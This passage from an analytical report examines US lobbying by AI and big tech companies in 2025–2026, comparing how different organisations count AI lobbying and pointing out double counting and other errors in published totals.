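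Lawmakers have moved on to tougher measures than the GAIN AI Act, which would have made Chinese customers wait their turn for chips. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the new defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The most important of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which the government allows into China case by case.

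Congress has not yet passed the package. Nvidia's report on its lobbying during these weeks is due on 20 January 2027.

### What Meta, Microsoft and Google list

The three larger companies lobby on so many subjects that AI is only one item on a long list. Axios' summaries of their recent reports give an idea of the mix:

| Company and quarter | Topics that mention AI | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
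| Meta, second quarter of 2026 | AI transparency | Online child safety, privacy, energy infrastructure |
| Microsoft, first quarter of 2026 | AI in education | Tax, digital trade, children's online safety, software patents, cloud, copyright |
| Google, first quarter of 2026 | AI workforce training | Children's online safety, copyright, chips |

Axios reported that in the second quarter of 2025, Google also lobbied on online advertising, piracy and European competition policy, while Meta lobbied on misinformation and spectrum (the radio frequencies that the government allocates). Meta's first-quarter report for 2026 covered encryption and the movement of data across borders.

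Children's safety is a recurring subject. In late 2024 Meta was lobbying on the Kids Online Safety Act and a companion privacy bill, and Axios judged that it had more at stake in them than any other company. In the last quarter of 2025, Google lobbied on at least a dozen bills on AI and children's online safety, according to Axios. Meta also lobbied on AI chip exports, according to the same report, as a buyer of chips rather than a seller like Nvidia.

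These companies also have far more lobbyists than the AI labs do. In the first quarter of 2026 Alphabet had 88 and Meta had 86, including people at outside firms, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026). One of those firms, Jeffries Strategies, represents Google and Meta, and its founder used to work on public policy at Google.

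### Why their totals have no AI share

Meta's reports, like OpenAI's, give only one total for all issues, so they don't show how much of its $26.29 million went to lobbying on AI.

The number of topics a company lobbies on does not show how much it spent on AI lobbying. Axios lists seven topics for Microsoft in the first quarter of 2026, when the company spent about $2.4 million on lobbying. Only one mentions AI, so an equal split would put AI lobbying at about $340,000. But cloud and copyright also involve AI, because Microsoft runs AI models in its cloud and the main copyright dispute in Congress concerns AI training. Adding those two topics triples the estimate to about $1 million. Both estimates assume that Microsoft's lobbyists gave each topic equal time, and nothing suggests they did.

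The topics also overlap. A bill on children's safety might cover chatbots as well as social media, and "energy infrastructure" could mean power for AI data centres. One meeting with a senator's staff could deal with all of these, and even the lobbyist might struggle to say how much of it was about AI.

Outside firms' reports have the same flaw. Bloomberg Government found that all of Jeffries Strategies' disclosed 2025 revenue came from clients in AI or with AI policy issues. Those clients were Google, Amazon, Meta and Uber, which also lobby on many other issues. Bloomberg Government warns that revenue from a report listing several issues may not all be for AI work.

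The reports can establish only that AI was among the subjects of lobbying and that the amount spent on it was no more than the total. This upper limit is fairly informative for Nvidia, because chips and AI dominate its reports, but it provides very little information about Meta's spending on AI lobbying.

### Preemption

The same vagueness hides lobbying on preemption, the use of federal law to override state laws. Several AI companies want preemption because they would rather follow one national standard than fifty state ones. Meta and OpenAI have opposed state regulation of AI on these grounds, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Critics usually object that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so blocking the states' laws could leave nothing in their place.

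In mid-2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's tax-and-spending bill. States that kept regulating would have lost federal broadband funding, as Minkin describes. Senate Republicans were among those who objected, and Congress removed the provision shortly before passing the bill.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. Eight days earlier, Huang had been in Washington urging members of Congress to oppose state regulation, according to the Revolving Door Project. An executive order can't cancel state laws on its own, though, and a later president can withdraw it. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was already working on a bill to make the policy more durable.

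After the White House published a framework for AI legislation in March 2026, lobbyists who had focused on the White House for more than a year said they would turn back to Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress* (2026). One of them was Greta Joynes, who heads the technology practice at Brownstein, Nvidia's lobbying firm.

Very little of this is visible in the companies' reports:

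- Anthropic came closest to naming the proposed ban. In the second quarter of 2025 it lobbied on "AI provisions in the reconciliation bill", in Axios' words. The reconciliation bill was the tax-and-spending bill.
- Meta's issues for the fourth quarter of 2025 included AI regulation, which could mean federal rules, state rules or both.
- Google's topics for the second quarter of 2025, as Axios summarised them, included AI but not state laws.
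- Microsoft's topics for the first quarter of 2026 included AI in education but, again, not state laws.
- Nvidia listed "issues related to artificial intelligence" in the quarter when Huang was arguing against state regulation, and said that this work involved no specific legislation.
- OpenAI wrote only "artificial intelligence" that quarter, alongside subjects such as copyright and cybersecurity.

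A search of the reports for "preemption" would therefore miss companies that lobbied for it under a broader label, as well as their work in state capitals. Joynes told Bloomberg Government in 2025 that clients were pressing their case in Washington while "playing Whac-a-Mole at the state level".

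## How AI lobbying is counted, and why the totals differ

Four organisations publish the best-known totals for AI lobbying, and each measures something different. OpenSecrets counts clients whose reports mention AI. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, counts lobbyists. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* adds up lobbying firms' income. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) adds up everything that selected companies and trade groups spent on lobbying, whatever the subject.

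| Source | Reports included | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSecrets | Those that mention AI | Clients | 158 in 2022, 774 in 2025 |
| Tanglis and O'Grady | Those that mention AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles | Individual lobbyists | 1,332 in 2022, 3,570 in 2025 |
| Bloomberg Government | Outside firms' reports that mention AI or related terms | Dollars | Almost $130 million in 2025 |
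| Issue One | All those of 11 companies and their main trade groups | Dollars | $41.8 million in the first half of 2026 |

### Clients and lobbyists

OpenSecrets searches lobbying reports for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*. It counts any organization that mentions either term, so a hospital that refers to AI once counts as much as OpenAI.

The totals also depend on when someone looks them up. For 2023, *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) gave 451 clients, while ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* gave 460. Late and amended reports probably account for the difference. Part-year figures are more misleading. Before 2024 was over, ABC News reported that the number "grew slightly" to 462 that year, but the final count was 648.

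TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) gives the full-year figure but wrongly describes the rise from 458 clients to 648 as a 141 percent increase. The increase is 41 percent, since 648 is 141 percent *of* 458. The error obscures a slowdown in growth, because the number of clients nearly tripled in 2023, then grew by 41 percent in 2024 and 19 percent in 2025.

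Tanglis and O'Grady searched House records for a wider set of terms, though 90 percent of the lobbyists they found in 2025 had mentioned AI itself. Of the 13,699 federal lobbyists OpenSecrets counted that year, 26 percent worked on AI issues at least once, up from 11 percent in 2022. Most of those who worked on AI also lobby on other subjects.

Public Citizen has counted "lobbyists" in two ways, and comparing its headline figure for 2023 with its 2025 figure understates growth. Its *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* gives a figure of more than 3,400 for 2023, but this counts a lobbyist once for every client, and only 2,136 different people were involved. The 2025 figure of 3,570 counts each person once, and is 62 percent higher than the 2,210 counted by the same method for 2023. There were 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs in 2025.

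### Dollars

OpenSecrets found that organisations lobbying on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on lobbying that year, as Public Citizen notes. This is the largest dollar figure but the least useful, because it covers every issue they lobbied on, including, for example, everything the U.S. Chamber of Commerce spent lobbying on tax.

Bloomberg Government comes closer to measuring AI work, but its total both overcounts and undercounts. It counts the whole fee from any report that matches its keywords, which include "robotics", "big data" and "smart glasses", even if most of the work was on something else. It also leaves out the reports companies file for their own in-house lobbying, which accounts for most of the largest companies' spending. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000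 for AI-related lobbying, OpenAI $330,000 and Microsoft $772,000. Each sum is just under a third of the company's total lobbying spending that quarter.

The $130 million also includes money from opponents of the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI training, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

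Bloomberg Government's 2026 figures don't seem to continue its earlier series. Oprysko reports AI-related revenue of $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier, which implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. But Bloomberg Government had found only $92 million for the first three quarters of 2025. For both figures to fit one series, revenue would have had to jump to $39 million in the first quarter, fall to an average of about $26.5 million in the next two and recover to $37.2 million in the fourth. A change in the search terms is a more likely explanation.

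Issue One's $41.8 million total measures two quarters of lobbying by the tech industry, including Snap, X and TikTok's owners, not just AI lobbying. The choice of companies greatly affects the total. Amazon spent $17.89 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, but Issue One's company figures for the two quarters add up to nearly the whole $41.8 million without it. Those figures also show that the article's subtitle is wrong to assign the $41.8 million to April to June alone, because the second quarter accounts for only about $21.5 million.

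### Outside fees in the totals for Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia

A company's own lobbying report already includes the fees it pays to outside firms. Legis1's "combined" total of $4.94 million for Anthropic adds $1.02 million in outside firms' fees to the $3.92 million in the company's own reports, so it counts most of those fees twice. Only the fees from 2023, before Anthropic filed its own reports, are counted once.

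The totals in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* appear to contain the same error:

| Period | Washington Examiner | Anthropic's own reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | $180,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.18 million | $1.01 million | $170,000 |
| 2023 to 2025 | just over $5.1 million | about $3.8 million, all from 2024 and 2025 | about $1.3 million |

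The first company figure comes from LegiList, a site that republishes lobbying records, and the second from Legis1.

The fees of Anthropic's outside lobbying firms are about the right size to explain the differences between the totals. Anthropic had three such firms in the third quarter of 2025. Aquia Group's fees were about $60,000 a quarter, judging by its reports. Continental Strategy had earned $180,000 since May, or about $90,000 for each of its two reports. That would leave $20,000 of the $170,000 difference for Tower 19, which is plausible for a small contract.

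The long-run total fits too. The Washington Examiner reports that Anthropic had paid Aquia and Continental nearly $1 million between them, and Tower 19 about a quarter of a million. Adding those fees to the company's own $3.8 million gives about $5 million, and the firms that Anthropic hired in late 2025 could supply the rest. The correct total is about $4 million: the company's own reports for 2024 and 2025, plus its outside firms' fees for 2023. (The Examiner puts those at $210,000. TechCrunch, using OpenSecrets data, has $280,000, the same as PowerMap.)

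POGO's total of $7.5 million for lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026 is harder to check. POGO put the increase from the second quarter at 23 percent, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. The companies' own reports for that quarter add up to $4.42 million, about $1.7 million less.

Fees paid to outside firms could explain most of the gap. If Anthropic and OpenAI paid these firms the same share of their spending as in the first quarter, the fees came to about $1 million. Nvidia's fees are less certain, but $250,000 a quarter is a reasonable guess, because Bloomberg Government describes the recording industry's $1 million as rivalling what Nvidia paid in 2025. The total would be about $1.25 million, or three quarters of the gap. Some of the remainder might be fees to the three firms Anthropic added in the first half of 2026, or fees for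 work that Bloomberg Government didn't class as AI-related. POGO could also have counted an amended report along with the original.

Double counting is therefore the most likely explanation, but proving it would require the fees for the second quarter. POGO's total for the period since the start of 2024 has a similar problem. It is about $37 million for the three companies, while their own figures add up to roughly $28 million.

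The error would also affect growth rates. If the three companies spent nearly $6 million in the third quarter, as 24 ore reported, their spending rose by about a third. POGO's figure of 23 percent would be too low, even though its dollar total is too high.

Published growth rates for Anthropic also differ because they start from different dates:

- Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* has an increase of more than 330 percent, comparing 2025 with 2024.
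- Food & Water Watch's *AI Giants Anthropic and Open AI Supercharged Lobbying Spending Under Trump* (2026) has 494 percent, comparing the five quarters after Trump took office with the five before.
- The Washington Examiner has 511 percent, comparing the last quarter of 2025 with the first quarter of 2024. It attributes the rise to Trump's second term, which began almost ten months after that first quarter ended.

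The first two are consistent with the company's own reports. The five-quarter comparison gives a larger number mainly because it includes the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent more than twice as much as in all of 2024.

### Alphabet's $5.3 million and Google's $3.57 million

Issue One reported that Alphabet spent $5.3 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, while Axios reported $3.57 million for Google. Both figures can be right because Alphabet owns other companies that lobby.

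The largest of these seems to be Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Anthropic, OpenAI and Waymo together spent $4.3 million that quarter, according to Everything-PR, a trade site that cites Bloomberg Government. Anthropic and OpenAI spent $3.17 million of that, which leaves about $1.1 million for Waymo, or roughly two thirds of the gap between Alphabet and Google. Other Alphabet businesses may account for the remaining $600,000.

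Double counting is a less likely cause. Issue One's figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia match the companies' own reports, so it evidently didn't add outside fees to those figures.

The gap also appears in the first quarter, when Issue One had $4.1 million for Alphabet, as Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the big tech companies, reported, while Axios had $2.9 million for Google. The half-year total is about $6.5 million for Google and $9.4 million for Alphabet. Alphabet's total is better for studying corporate power, while Google's is closer to what a study of AI models needs, although it also includes lobbying on subjects such as online advertising.

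### Influence outside the reports

Even with all these errors corrected, the totals would leave out a lot of the money that companies spend on influence in Washington, some of which goes to advisers who don't have to register. Ian Kalin, chief executive of the defence AI company TurbineOne, told Bloomberg Government that he works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on how to present AI. The firm was among the top 20 for AI-related lobbying income in 2025, but it isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose what TurbineOne pays it.

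Public relations and policy staff are also hard to see in lobbying reports. Employees who write policy papers or speak to journalists appear only if their work supports lobbying, and then only as part of the total. According to *AI Lobby Expands*, OpenAI had 15 outside lobbyists in 2024 and 35 people in its global affairs department, which it expected to expand to 50 by the end of the year.

Trade groups file lobbying reports under their own names. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, spent $125,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025 and $360,000 in the third, according to OpenSecrets. OpenAI's total should include its share of the coalition's spending, but OpenAI's reports don't show what the coalition lobbied for.

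The Data Center Coalition also works through electricity regulation. PJM Interconnection, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees, runs the wholesale power market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. It consults interested companies about its rules, which can affect how data centres get power and who pays for it. A consulting firm run by Rich Glick, a former FERC chairman, represents the coalition in those consultations. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that this kind of work does not show up in lobbying data.

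Election spending is much larger than any of these lobbying totals. Before the 2026 midterms, AI companies, executives and investors put more than $180 million into super PACs and "dark money" groups linked to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is more than four times Issue One's lobbying total for the first half of 2026. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and dark money groups do so without disclosing their donors.

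Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. OpenAI's lobbying reports don't include this money because it was a personal political donation, not lobbying by the company.

### Whether the lobbying has held back regulation

Tanglis and O'Grady argue that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". They found that corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the lobbyist-client pairs in 2025, and that by early 2026 Congress had not meaningfully regulated AI.

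Both facts are consistent with their claim, but also with a Congress too divided to act. Members have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, according to POGO, and most bills on any subject fail. Causation could also run the other way, with the prospect of regulation leading companies to hire lobbyists. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Oprysko that companies had been lobbying on AI "in the abstract" a year earlier and now had real government actions to respond to.

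Lawmakers and lobbyists have given more direct evidence. In 2024 they told ABC News that the industry's campaign had succeeded, and pointed to the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, said lobbyists constantly argued that the United States should not copy the European Union's AI law. His account shows what the industry wanted, but it is weaker evidence that lobbying kept Congress from acting. Lobbyists also have an interest in telling clients that their work succeeds.

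Issue One relies more on particular episodes. It reports that the White House intervened to spare Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. It also reports that Meta tried to insert legal immunity for the industry into the Kids Online Safety Act. These episodes are better evidence of influence than a spending total because they show what a company wanted or received. But they concern child safety more than AI, and the White House intervention may have resulted more from the executives' relationships with Trump than from the work of registered lobbyists.

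Lobbying success doesn't reliably rise with spending, either. Raw Story, reporting on an Issue One study, lists the deal to sell TikTok's US business among the industry's wins, though TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had cut its lobbying spending from $10.4 million in 2024 to $8.3 million in 2025.

The bigger spenders also lost two of the main AI fights of 2025. According to the Washington Examiner, OpenAI and Google supported the proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, while Anthropic opposed it. Congress dropped the ban, although Google alone spent about four times as much on lobbying that year as Anthropic. Nvidia then defeated the GAIN AI Act, although Microsoft and Amazon backed it and together spent more than five times as much as Nvidia. These comparisons are crude, because the totals cover every issue and many others took part in both fights, but they suggest that the biggest spender doesn't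 always win.

Lobbyists often describe their work as education. Craig Albright of The Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told ABC News that members of Congress "want to be educated" about AI. This is probably partly true, because few lawmakers have a technical background and the subject changes quickly. Education can also be a way to gain influence. Varun Krovi, who lobbies for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called it "incredibly powerful" because it lets lobbyists build trust without asking for a vote. Academics told ABC News that they struggle to compete for lawmakers' attention.

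AI lobbying totals include many newer clients that want something other than weaker regulation. Oprysko found that some newcomers mainly want government contracts and others want to keep up with events in Washington. Coretsu, a start-up that sells AI tools to the government, paid five lobbying firms $610,000 in the first quarter of 2026, more than Anthropic paid its outside firms.

Some AI companies favour more oversight, as a POGO article notes. In November 2024 Anthropic called for "targeted" federal regulation within 18 months, TechCrunch reported. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO in the same article that "all of the money" was against regulation.

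A company can also favour regulation out of self-interest. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would burden its competitors. Anthropic's opposition to the ban on state laws fits both his explanation and a sincere concern about safety. Choosing between them requires knowing which rules Anthropic asked for and whom they would burden.

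Spending totals combine money spent for and against a measure, so Anthropic's opposition to the ban on state AI laws and Google's support for it both count as AI lobbying. The totals also don't show what Congress would have done without the lobbying. A company that spends $1 million to stop a bill with no chance of passing adds as much to the totals as one that spends $1 million and changes the result.
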